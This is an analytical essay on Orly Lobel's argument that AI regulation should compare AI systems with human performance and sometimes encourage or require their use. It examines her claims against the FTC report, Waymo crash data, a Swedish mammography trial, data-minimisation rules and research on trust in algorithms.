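# Orly Lobel's "The Law of AI for Good": human baselines and a duty to use AI

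## What does Lobel's article argue, and what was it arguing against?

In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), a Florida Law Review article, the law professor Orly Lobel argues that governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as if it were mainly a source of harm. She says American and European lawmakers work hard to prevent errors, bias and intrusions by AI systems but give little thought to how the same systems could improve health, safety or equality. She wants regulators to compare AI with the people who do the same work now, promote the systems that do it better, and in some cases let people insist on a machine's decision.

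Lobel teaches at the University of San Diego, where she directs a centre on employment and labour policy, and she has spent much of her career on the regulation of work. In early research, she found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had too few inspectors and too little money to detect and deter many of the risks it was supposed to police. She repeatedly cites a shortage of qualified people in her case for AI.

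Lobel (2022) first made that case to general readers in *The Equality Machine*, which held that nobody can stop technological development but that societies can steer it towards equality. Vido (2023) retells two of the book's examples in *Digital dreams*, a review for the Australian magazine Inside Story. In one, researchers used AI to go through 340,000 reports of injuries and deaths linked to medical devices, and found that 67 per cent involved women. In the other, an analysis of decades of US Supreme Court transcripts showed how often people interrupted the female justices, and the court changed its rules so that justices ask questions in order of seniority. Vido thought such cases promising, but complained that Lobel said little about the policy reforms needed in response.

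The article partly fills that gap, though it is not a reply to Vido. Lobel posted a draft on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, in January 2023, two months before the review. The journal published the final version on 30 November. The printed text covers an executive order from the end of October, so she was still revising it late in the year.

### The laws and policies Lobel criticises

Lobel opposes an attitude she calls the "techlash". The word first meant a backlash against the big technology companies, but she uses it for a wider suspicion of digital technology itself, which she finds in press coverage, in books such as Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and in law. Most of her legal argument is about six laws and policies.

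Two of them are European. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the collection and use of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by a computer alone. The draft AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, would have banned some uses of AI as an unacceptable risk. Most of the draft's duties fell on a class of "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and credit, so Lobel overstates its reach when she writes that it would also put general limits on all AI applications. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025.

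Lobel points to two bills introduced in Congress in 2022. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess the automated systems they use in important decisions and consider whether to limit or prohibit some uses. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have made data minimisation, the rule that no one should collect more personal data than a stated purpose needs, part of federal law, with extra restrictions on sensitive information such as location and health records. Lobel describes both bills as pending, but they had lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Sponsors reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in September 2023, and that version also lapsed.

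The remaining two came from the Biden White House. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) was a statement of principles without legal force. One of its principles was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems and turn to a "human fallback". The executive order of October 2023 dealt mainly with serious risks from the most powerful models, such as help with biological weapons, but also covered privacy, discrimination and jobs. Lobel acknowledges that it called for investment in AI research, but as a relatively small part of the order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

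As of late 2026, only the two European laws are binding. The American items are now evidence of how policymakers thought in 2022 and 2023, which is mostly how Lobel uses them.

Lobel criticizes the whole group for treating human decision-making as the "gold standard" and the lawful default while limiting automation and data collection. This criticism fits some of the texts much better than others. Article 22 and the human fallback do favor a person over a machine, regardless of which decides better. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a poor example. Lobel quotes its passage about limits and prohibitions from a list of required assessments, but that list began with the process the AI system was to replace. Companies would have had to describe that process, record its known harms and failures, and state the benefits they expected from the change. This is close to the comparison Lobel says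 policymakers neglect.

### A conditional thesis

In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel calls the dangers of AI "real and significant", listing inaccuracy, manipulation, concentration of power, job loss, exclusion, hacking and security breakdowns. She says her argument does not depend on anyone having exaggerated them. She objects to counting the harm that an AI system might do while leaving out the harm that continues when nobody uses it. A regulator who does this will tend to favour whatever is already in place, even where it is worse.

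In a 2019 working paper that Lobel cites, Matthew Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to identify workplaces that OSHA might have inspected. They estimated that these inspections would have averted more than twice as many injuries as the actual ones and produced over $1 billion in social value across the decade they studied. The estimates carry less weight than a trial would, because the inspections never took place, but they give some idea of how much can be lost by not using AI, which a list of AI's failures leaves out.

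Lobel's thesis is therefore conditional. She argues that the law should support AI where it does better than the alternatives, and she does not object to restricting it where it does not. She surveys uses of AI in climate, medicine, education, disability and law enforcement, but says that she is not evaluating these systems and wants policymakers to do so. She adds that even readers who doubt that a given tool is safer or fairer today can accept that the law should plan for when a better version is. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also means that the article alone cannot establish how often AI does better than the alternatives.

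Lobel traces the asymmetry to six "automation fallacies", which she finds throughout the public debate:

1. The human/machine double standard: people demand perfection from AI and do not ask how well humans do the same task.
2. AI as static and fixed: they take one failure as proof against a technology that keeps improving.
3. Ignoring scarcity: they compare AI with the best specialists, whom many people will never get to see.
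4. Risks loom larger than gains: they weigh the dangers of using a tool and forget the dangers of going without it.
5. Adopt or ban: they debate whether to permit a technology or prohibit it, and overlook the many ways of governing its use.
6. Distributional assumptions: they presume that AI and data collection hurt the most vulnerable people most.

Lobel traces many of these fallacies to a failure to compare. Yet "fallacy" is a strong word for some of them. Ignoring the harms of inaction is a mistake in reasoning whatever the facts are. But whether AI deepens inequality is a factual question. Lobel concludes from the research for her book that AI often supports equality or could do so, though not always. Someone who reads the same evidence more pessimistically has not made a logical error. Nor is it always a fallacy to object to a technology that may improve. One bad result is no reason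 to reject it permanently, but next year's version does not help a person whom today's version wrongly turns down for a job.

### The FTC report on online harms

Lobel uses the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, as an extended example. In a spending law for 2021, Congress told the FTC to study whether and how AI could help find, remove or otherwise deal with a list of online harms, including scams, fake reviews, illegal drug sales, sexual exploitation, harassment and election misinformation. Congress also asked for recommendations, including laws to advance these uses of AI. The FTC delivered its 82-page report in June 2022.

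In announcing its report, the FTC urged policymakers to exercise "great caution" with detection tools because they are inaccurate, miss context, and can discriminate or block lawful speech. Their need for data also gives companies a motive for more surveillance. In the report, the agency called the tools "rudimentary" and advised Congress to "generally steer clear" of laws that require or pressure companies to use them. It added that laws forcing platforms to take content down quickly might not survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

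The commissioners voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress. Noah Phillips, who voted against it, said the agency had not done the study Congress ordered. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms...* (2022), Phillips complained that the FTC had spent its twelve months on "a kind of literature review" instead of interviewing or surveying the people and companies that use AI against these harms, and that the report contained no serious cost-benefit analysis. But Khan (2022), the agency's chair, thanked the staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners" in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*. Both may be right, since Phillips was partly objecting that the staff had not sought input from everyone relevant. Lobel reports his accusation in a footnote that does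 not mention Khan's answer.

Lobel's own objections go further than Phillips's. She calls the middle of the report a "treasure trove" of useful applications, which she says the FTC buried between warnings. The agency did not compare AI with human moderation, which is error-prone and short of staff, and which harms moderators psychologically by exposing them to disturbing material all day. It took the persistence of hate speech online as a sign that the tools do not work, although a problem can persist because a good tool is not yet widely used. The FTC also saw an arms race with bad actors as a reason for government to hold back, while Lobel thinks it is a reason to try harder. Above all, she complains that the agency offered no way to develop, test or scale up the tools, which was what Congress had wanted to know.

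The FTC's announcement supports her on that last point. In it, the agency notes that Congress wanted recommendations for laws to advance the use of AI, then suggests that lawmakers consider legal frameworks to keep AI tools from causing additional harm. The agency justified the switch by saying that the big platforms were already using such tools. That is a reasonable thing to tell Congress, but it leaves the original question largely unanswered. The missing comparison with human moderators also matters, because it is hard to judge "rudimentary" tools without knowing the alternatives.

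Lobel is less fair about the advice against mandates. The FTC worried about free speech, and a law that pushes platforms to delete posts fast will lead them to delete lawful ones too. This is true whether software or an overworked employee does the deleting, so the worry does not depend on a double standard between humans and machines. Lobel quotes this passage, then criticises the FTC's conclusion without answering its argument. She also promises in her introduction that the report will exhibit all six fallacies, but her case study claims only "some, if not all", and she names four when she applies her labels to the report. Adopt-or-ban is not among the four. That charge would have been hard to support, since the FTC expected companies to go on using the tools "with or without federal encouragement" and proposed safeguards for them.

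Although Phillips dissented, he generally agreed with the FTC that these tools call for care, according to an account of the commission's meeting published on the legal site JD Supra. His dissent supports Lobel's complaint about the study's quality much better than it supports her enthusiasm for automation.

### Compare, encourage, sometimes require

Lobel argues instead that regulators should hold people and machines to the same measures of safety, fairness, transparency and efficiency, and prefer whichever does better. She would have them encourage the AI systems that pass by testing them, funding them, promoting their spread and ensuring that the necessary data exist. To secure the data, she proposes "data maximization", a right to complete and connected datasets, as a counterpart to data minimisation. Where the machine's advantage is clear, she thinks the law should sometimes require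 its use, through a right to automated decision-making that may exclude people from the decision altogether. She presents these rights as additions to existing protections of privacy and human review, though she admits that they will sometimes conflict with those protections.

Lobel's proposals would give the state more to do, although her criticism of so many regulations can make her look like a deregulator. She blames the narrowness of those regulations on a legal tradition that sees law as a set of restraints and neglects its use for planning and investment. She wants public bodies to check what AI can do, buy it, subsidise it and sometimes require its use.

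Unlike Lobel's article, Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for deregulation. Dickinson starts from a similar diagnosis: societies marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with the printing press and are doing with ChatGPT. But he offers "a defense of doing less". He argues that courts should apply the general law of fraud, injury and contract to AI case by case, and that new statutes aimed at particular technologies should be rare because they tend to entrench the largest companies and go out of date.

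Lobel and Dickinson disagree largely about how much a regulator can know. Her programme needs public bodies that can tell when an AI system outperforms people and revise that judgment as the system changes. Dickinson, who draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, doubts that legislatures and agencies can gather information that is so scattered and changes so quickly. If he is right, the problem applies as much to a rule that requires AI as to one that forbids it.

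## Should regulators judge AI against human performance?

Lobel's programme depends on showing that an AI system does better than a specified alternative before a public body promotes the system or requires its use. Lobel mostly compares AI with the people who do the work now. That baseline is a sensible place to start, but it can refer to several different groups, and for some tasks there are good reasons to expect more of a machine than of a person.

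### The argument for comparison

Lobel begins with "ought implies can", the Kantian idea that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. She concludes that regulators should measure AI against what people or machines can achieve now, not against an ideal that neither reaches. For example, she thinks comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is more useful than expecting zero crashes. She calls the demand for zero crashes the riskier path, presumably because human drivers keep crashing while regulators wait.

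Lobel's proposal to hold people and machines to the same measures also requires a realistic picture of how well people perform. She complains about headlines saying that a radiology algorithm did no better than two highly trained radiologists, when most patients will never have two such people look at their scan. She sees a similar distortion in early research on predicting reoffending, where experimenters gave the human participants feedback on their accuracy during the task. She thinks this inflated the human scores, which even then were only similar to those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts.

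Lobel argues that people neglect the risks of not using AI because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. She observes that journalists are quick to question a radiology algorithm's accuracy but hardly ever ask why a regulator has not approved one as the safest procedure.

"Ought implies can" supports this argument less than Lobel suggests. The principle rules out impossible standards, but a machine may be able to meet a standard stricter than human performance. Her own wording allows for this, since she would compare AI with what humans *or machines* can currently do. On that reading, a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers but crashes twice as often as a rival self-driving car might still fail the standard.

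Lobel's earlier book sets an easier test. An algorithm passes if it is "safer, fairer, and more unbiased relative to what came before it", as quoted in Roberts's *The Health Equity Machine?*, a response to the book that the Yale Journal on Regulation published online in March 2023. A system can pass this test and still be worse than something else already on the market.

### How the baseline decides the result

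Suppose an AI system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, while two specialists reading the scans together miss 8 and a generalist working alone misses 15. The AI would pass if regulators compared it with the generalist but fail if they compared it with the specialists.

Now suppose a health service sends half its scans to pairs of specialists and half to lone generalists. It misses 11.5 cancers in 100 on average, so giving every scan to the AI would lower the average to 10. If a share *p* of patients get the specialists, the service misses 15 − 7*p* in 100, and the AI does better on average whenever *p* is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. But the patients who used to have specialists are now worse off, because the misses in their group rise from 8 to 10. If the service keeps its specialists and gives the AI only the generalists' scans, it misses 9 in 100 on average and neither group is worse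 off. So regulators can also go wrong with a realistic baseline, if they consider only whether to use the AI for every scan or for none.

The example also leaves out false alarms. An AI that flagged every scan as suspicious would miss no cancers but would be useless.

### The standard in British law

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up safety principles for self-driving vehicles with two aims. The vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the country's roads should be safer with them than they would otherwise be. The second aim is very close to Lobel's comparison. The first is more demanding than a comparison with the drivers now on the road, some of whom are drunk, distracted or careless.

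The official text of the Act still marks this section as prospective, meaning that it is not yet in force. The government consulted on a draft of the principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, and no higher. Some people had told the department that this was too low for machines that do not tire or drink. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a stricter rule would delay the vehicles and the safety benefits it expects from them. Lobel accuses regulators of ignoring such losses from not using AI.

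The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no self-driving fleet of any size, and trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision records are incomplete in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft therefore describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, on the assumption that vehicles that drive like careful people will be as safe as they are. Lobel's approach has the same difficulty, because a regulator often has to decide before there are results to compare, and only wide use of the system produces them.

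### Waymo's crash record

In the United States such results now exist only for Waymo, a robotaxi operator that began as Google's self-driving car project. Unlike its competitors, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer crashes, or about 841 fewer over that distance.

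Waymo based the human figure on police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It left out freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also added an allowance for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which are 32 per cent of the total by a federal estimate. The allowance makes Waymo look better, but the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters without it.

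The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, reports its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Their injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same reduction that Waymo itself had found. IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage.

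The result varies by place and type of crash. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo, counting injury crashes over a longer period, reports 90 per cent fewer in San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. This probably explains part of the gap but cannot explain why Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

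All these figures compare the cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the figures do not directly show that the cars would meet the British standard, although such a wide gap makes it more likely.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. In San Francisco another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV had already restricted the service in May after similar incidents. Waymo had made changes, but its cars kept driving into construction zones. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

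Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about the roads covered by the ban. The DMV let the cars stay on city streets, where the evidence is good. The ban is therefore not a clear case of the double standard Lobel describes, in which a regulator punishes a few errors by cars that are much safer than people. A full comparison would also include how often human drivers enter closed construction zones, and neither Waymo's figures nor the incidents cited by the DMV supply that rate. Without it, repeated failures after an attempted repair were reasonable grounds for a limited ban.

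Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a years-long record may not describe the cars now on the road. Lobel treats change as a reason not to hold old failures against AI, but it is also a reason to give old successes less weight. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to spread.

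### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has been tested in a stronger kind of study, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) compared radiologists who used AI with the usual two radiologists working without it. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for those without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant, so it is less certain that the extra detections spared women a later diagnosis.

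Lobel objected to using two radiologists as the baseline because most patients do not have access to two. In this trial, radiologists with AI support beat that baseline, a stronger result than her argument requires. Because the trial did not test AI alone, it supports giving the tool to doctors but does not show what would happen in a clinic that had the software and no radiologist.

### Which decision-maker is easier to inspect?

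Lobel's supporters in the 2023 symposium, responding to the book, added that human errors are harder to see. Lemley, in *Discrimination and the Human Algorithm*, argues that "all advantages are comparative" and that AI systems "have to show their work". He says a judge always knows whether a defendant is a man or a woman and undoubtedly takes it into account, but does not mention it when explaining the sentence. He suspects that people object to biased algorithms largely because they can see the bias, rather than because algorithms have a worse record. Arnow-Richman, in *Can We Build an Equality Machine?*, makes a similar point while setting out Lobel's position. She calls the human mind the ultimate "black box" because people rely on stereotypes and mistaken assumptions that they cannot see in themselves.

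Slobogin, in *Technology is Not the Boogeyman*, applies the argument to American prisons. He thinks statistical risk assessment could identify the prisoners most likely to commit further violence, less than 20 per cent of the total, and help courts release most of the others early. He says algorithms judge this risk more accurately than people and with less bias, and that any remaining bias is easier to find and correct. They also make the trade-off explicit by showing a court roughly how many people it will detain needlessly and how many it will release wrongly.

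Yet Slobogin would require an algorithm to meet certain conditions no matter how badly judges do the same job. He wants the law to set accuracy thresholds. He would make companies disclose their data, or pay universities to develop the tools instead. He also thinks nobody should get a longer sentence on the basis of risk without a full hearing and a lawyer.

Lemley's claim is more convincing about patterns than about single decisions. An auditor with access to a program can run 10,000 case files through it twice, changing only the defendant's sex, and nobody can do that with a judge. But a person who wants to know why a system decided against them may learn very little. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that a language model's explanation of its decision may be plausible but unrelated to how it reached the decision.

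Philosophers disagree about whether this justifies a stricter standard for machines. John Zerilli and colleagues, whom Lobel cites, argued in 2019 that people justify their actions by giving reasons, that human decisions are often opaque too, and that algorithms should not have to provide a deeper kind of explanation. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One practical reason to agree with them is that people have long experience of how other people fail, and can plan for tired drivers and prejudiced managers, while a machine may fail in ways that nobody expects. Knowing how the machine works is one of the few ways to find out beforehand. This is an argument for more disclosure, but it does not show that a car with a much better crash record than human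 drivers should stay off the road.

### When a better average is not enough

Driving and cancer screening are favourable cases for Lobel because crashes and tumours are fairly easy to count. Many tasks have no such measure. Employers disagree about what makes a good hire, and they never see how the people they rejected would have done. In criminal justice, arrests are a poor test of both human and machine predictions. Slobogin points out that, because of racialised policing, a black person with three arrests may be no more dangerous than a white person with one.

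General-purpose systems make the comparison with human performance harder. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators tend to test and certify systems such as self-driving vehicles before use, but that rules of this kind are too specific to one activity to support general conclusions. An AI agent, which chooses how to reach a goal the user sets, may both book travel and move money. A regulator can compare it with people at each task, but no single measure of human performance covers all of them.

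An average can also improve while some people become less safe, like the patients in the example above who lost their specialists. Lobel includes fairness among her measures, but this helps only if the regulator looks at each group separately. The Department for Transport addressed this in its draft, writing that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

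Averages also don't show whether errors happen together. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake on a given night, the number who make it will usually be close to ten. If they are replaced by 1,000 cars that run the same program, and each night there is a 1 per cent chance of conditions the program cannot handle, the expected number of mistakes is still ten. But on 99 nights out of 100 there will be none, and on the other night there will be 1,000, which may be more than the emergency services can deal with. In hiring, an applicant whom one manager wrongly rejects can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same screening program, all of them may wrongly reject the same person.

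The three Waymo cars in one closure look like a small example of this. Lobel could answer that because the cars share a program, one update can correct them all overnight, which nobody can do for human drivers. That is an advantage when the update works, but Waymo's changes after the May incidents did not stop the problem.

Bugga and Price, in *Cycles and Loops*, another response to the book, doubt that a comparison will stay true once people start using the system. They describe a cycle in medicine in which biased doctors treat some minority patients worse, the patients withdraw or push back, and the doctors then label them as difficult. An AI system that starts out less biased than the doctors may gradually pick up their bias by learning from the records this produces. The change would be hard to notice, because all medical data come from human doctors and there may be no example of unbiased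 care to check against. They are also sceptical of combining people and machines to get the best of both, which they call a wonderful goal but "often illusory". The person may make the system less consistent, or defer to it when they should have spoken up.

In *Reply to the Dream Team*, Lobel agrees that benefits will not come about by accident. She answers that regulators should compare people and machines over time, considering which performs better today, how easily anyone can detect the flaws in each, and how much each can improve. This is a better test than a single comparison at approval, and it gives proper weight to Lemley's point about visible bias. It is also harder to apply, because regulators have to forecast improvement, and those who already favour the technology can always predict more improvement. Bugga and Price's example shows that a system can also get worse, so regulators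 have to repeat the comparison after approval. Britain plans to do this by requiring its transport secretary to assess how authorised self-driving vehicles perform and publish the conclusions every year.

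## How would the law encourage beneficial AI, and who would gain?

Comparing AI with people does not by itself bring good systems into use, and Lobel complains that proposals for doing so are "alarmingly rare".

### Testbeds, sandboxes, bounties and public money

A testbed is a controlled setting in which evaluators run competing AI systems on the same tasks and data. Lobel praises the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, better known for its semiconductor subsidies, for authorising the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, to set up AI testbeds. In a regulatory sandbox, a company offers its product to real customers for a limited time and in part of a market, while a regulator supervises and imposes safeguards. A sandbox can show things a testbed cannot, such as how a tired nurse will respond to a program's warnings, but it is less safe because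 it exposes some people to a product before anyone knows how good it is. A sandbox could also give Britain some of the early results it lacks on self-driving cars.

Bounties can find faults that the developer missed. Software companies and the US Department of Defense pay outside hackers to report security holes, and a bias bounty pays outsiders to show that a system treats some group unfairly. Lobel cites Twitter's 2021 contest on its photo-cropping program, whose winner showed that the program favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Twitter dissolved the team behind the contest the following year, which is a good reason to support Lobel's call for public bounties as well as corporate ones.

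A government that buys a lot of AI can also make disclosure a condition of sale. It might require a "model card", a short document showing how well a system performs for different demographic groups. It can pay for things that companies have little reason to produce, such as data on people who are not profitable customers. Lobel also proposes that agencies hold competitions between AI systems and help industries tell good products from bad ones. But officials who have funded, tested and promoted a system may be slow to admit that it has failed.

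### Two estimates of what AI could add

Matthew Johnson and colleagues estimated how many more injuries OSHA could have averted by targeting its inspections better. The agency had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random, so they could compare these with similar workplaces it had not picked. They found that an inspection averted 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of about 9 per cent. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would avert the most injuries, and based their estimate on targeting those workplaces. OSHA could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries, without estimating how much an inspection would help at each.

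The other study covers a system that a government put into use. In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues built a program, Eva, that used recent results from similar travellers to choose whom to test, while reserving some tests for groups on which it had little data. Lobel reports that Eva found at least twice as many infected travellers without symptoms as "traditional border screening", and sometimes four times as many. In their 2021 Nature paper, Bastani and colleagues put the figure at 1.85 times over the whole season and two to four times at the peak of travel.

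Those figures compare Eva with random testing. Eva found only 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as testing based on the published infection rates of their home countries. This second baseline is more useful because governments at the time commonly used such rates to set their border rules. The gain is still substantial for the same number of tests.

Eva, one of Lobel's best examples of AI for good, also complicates her argument about data because it followed data minimisation, a principle she thinks policymakers have taken too far. Bastani and colleagues recommend designing such systems around this principle. After consulting lawyers and epidemiologists, they used travellers' origin, age and sex. They did not ask for occupation, which might have improved the predictions, because it seemed too invasive.

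### Data maximisation

Lobel begins her case for more data with the people whom existing data leave out. Medical researchers excluded women and minorities from clinical trials for decades. Boston used a phone app that detected potholes as people drove over them, which favoured neighbourhoods where more people had smartphones. She argues that being left out of the data also harms people, and proposes a right to be included.

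The statistics support her. Suppose 10 per cent of patients in every group suffer a certain complication. With records from 10,000 patients, a developer's estimate of that rate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points, but with 100 records it may easily be 6 points out, which makes it nearly useless. Training can make the problem worse, because developers often set a program to minimise its average error. If a group supplies 5 per cent of the records, cutting its error rate by 10 points improves the average by only 0.5 points, less than the 0.95 points gained by cutting everyone else's by a single point.

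Detecting discrimination requires more sensitive data. In *The Transparency Machine*, a response to Lobel's book, Gillis notes that American lenders outside the mortgage market face limits on collecting the information about protected groups that they would need to monitor unequal effects. A lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot compare approval rates between races. Gillis also warns of an "algorithmic myth of colorblindness", since leaving race out of a program does not make it neutral. A postcode or a work history can carry much of the same information.

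In *The Machine in the Mirror*, another response to the book, Bornstein distinguishes cases where hiding identity helps from cases where it does harm. An employer that tests candidates with games designed to measure relevant skills may do well to hide their race and sex from whoever makes the hiring decision. But a program that learns from the CVs of past employees can pick up an old preference for men even if no CV contains the word "male". Correcting this requires regular audits and may require deliberately taking sex into account.

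More data does not correct every kind of bias. Roberts describes a program that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need, and so underestimated the needs of people who could not afford treatment. According to one study, such a program missed more than half of the Black patients who could have benefited. More spending records would not have fixed the problem, because spending was the wrong measure. Similarly, doctors underdiagnose pain in women and in patients of colour, so even complete records of their diagnoses would understate these patients' pain.

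Where data are missing, Roberts and her colleague Peter Salib propose letting a company first sell a product that is safe and reliable for the people its data represent. The company would then have a fixed time to gather data on everyone else, paid for with the early profits. Roberts gives the example of Myriad Genetics, which in 2018 launched a genetic test that was accurate only for women of exclusively European ancestry. After a public outcry, it obtained the data to extend the test to other women. The proposal would get useful products to market sooner, but the groups that medicine has neglected would again have to wait, so a great deal depends on what happens to a company that misses its deadline.

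All this conflicts with data minimisation, though less completely than Lobel suggests. A lender does not need to know an applicant's race to set an interest rate, so a strict minimisation rule would forbid the lender to ask. But if lawmakers recognise checking for bias as a separate purpose, the lender does need data on race for that purpose.

The European Union has moved in this direction since Lobel wrote. The GDPR generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin, health, religion and other sensitive matters. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November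 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The permission is consistent with Lobel's point that nobody can correct a disparity without measuring it, though it is much narrower than a right to complete datasets.

### Should the law restrict collection or misuse?

Lobel goes further in her reply to the symposium on the book, where she describes a shift from limiting data collection at the outset to regulating misuse and harm afterwards. She argues that privacy has often protected the powerful, for example by hiding domestic abuse from the state. She even imagines that under "conditions of democratic trust" millions of surveillance cameras could be used benevolently to protect people.

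The privacy scholar Hartzog (2024), in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, denies that rules on use are enough. He cites Lobel's book and article in a footnote, but he is criticising the wider belief that guardrails will let society enjoy AI's benefits. He argues that collecting information gives power to whoever holds it, even before any identifiable misuse. An employer who can read every message its staff send may discourage them from organising without ever punishing anyone. Companies also collect far more data than their services need. In a Consumer Reports study that Hartzog cites, nearly 48,000 companies had sent Facebook data about a single user. He expects people to protest at each new intrusion and then get used to it, which would make public tolerance a poor guide to what the law should allow.

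The possibility of a change of government makes the objection stronger. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials recorded religion in population registers for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers later used the registers to find Jews. Lobel herself raises the fear that American authorities could use tracking data to identify women who had sought abortions, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. She answers that abortion is a matter of equality, health and bodily integrity more than of privacy, and that the real danger is the attack on those rights. That may be true, but a phone's record of a woman's visit to a clinic could still be used against her.

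A rule against misuse protects people only while the government wants to enforce it. A new government can repeal the rule in weeks, but it cannot search records that nobody made. Lobel could reply that researchers also cannot go back and study an illness in women if nobody recorded their cases. Collecting data and failing to collect it can each cause permanent losses, which suggests deciding by type of data. Hospitals can count device injuries by sex, and an auditor can study a sample of loan applications, without anyone keeping a history of where each person has been. The case for collecting this medical and lending data is strong, and it does not depend on accepting the cameras.

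### Trust and disclosure

Lobel wants governments to study both people's refusal to use good AI systems, which limits the benefits, and their blind trust in bad ones, which increases the damage. She cites a Georgia Tech experiment in which people followed a robot along plainly wrong routes towards what seemed to be a burning building. She says the aim should be a mix of trust and scepticism that depends on how well a system works.

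Lobel doubts that telling people they are dealing with AI will always help. Her main evidence is *Do as AI Say* (2021), in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label. She takes this as a sign that a right to know about automation may inadvertently do harm.

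The experiment gives Lobel's argument less support than it appears to. Doctors with less expertise in reading X-rays did not rate advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. More importantly, inaccurate advice made the doctors' diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it carried. Gaube and colleagues therefore found a prejudice in the radiologists' ratings, but not that disclosure led to worse diagnoses. They also studied doctors weighing advice, while the laws Lobel questions mostly protect members of the public who may not realise they are talking to a machine. The AI Act as adopted kept the duty to tell them.

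Lobel also misdescribes a well-known study of algorithm aversion. She cites Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the claim that people become less trusting of machines "after realizing that bots outperform humans". The study found that people avoid algorithms, in the words of its title, "after seeing them err". Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts lost confidence in it because they forgave its mistakes less readily than a person's. This happened even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster, which may explain Lobel's wording. If mistakes cause the aversion, regulators should tell people in advance how often a system errs and how often humans do.

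Other studies she cites are more useful. People were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. People with diabetes were much more likely to use an algorithm to calculate insulin doses if they had used one before. Michael Yeomans and colleagues found that people distrusted a program that predicted which jokes they would find funny, although it did better than their friends and families. They trusted it more once the researchers explained that it worked like a poll of thousands of people. But other researchers found that making a model more transparent left people less able to notice its errors. So an explanation can increase trust without helping people judge when to trust a system.

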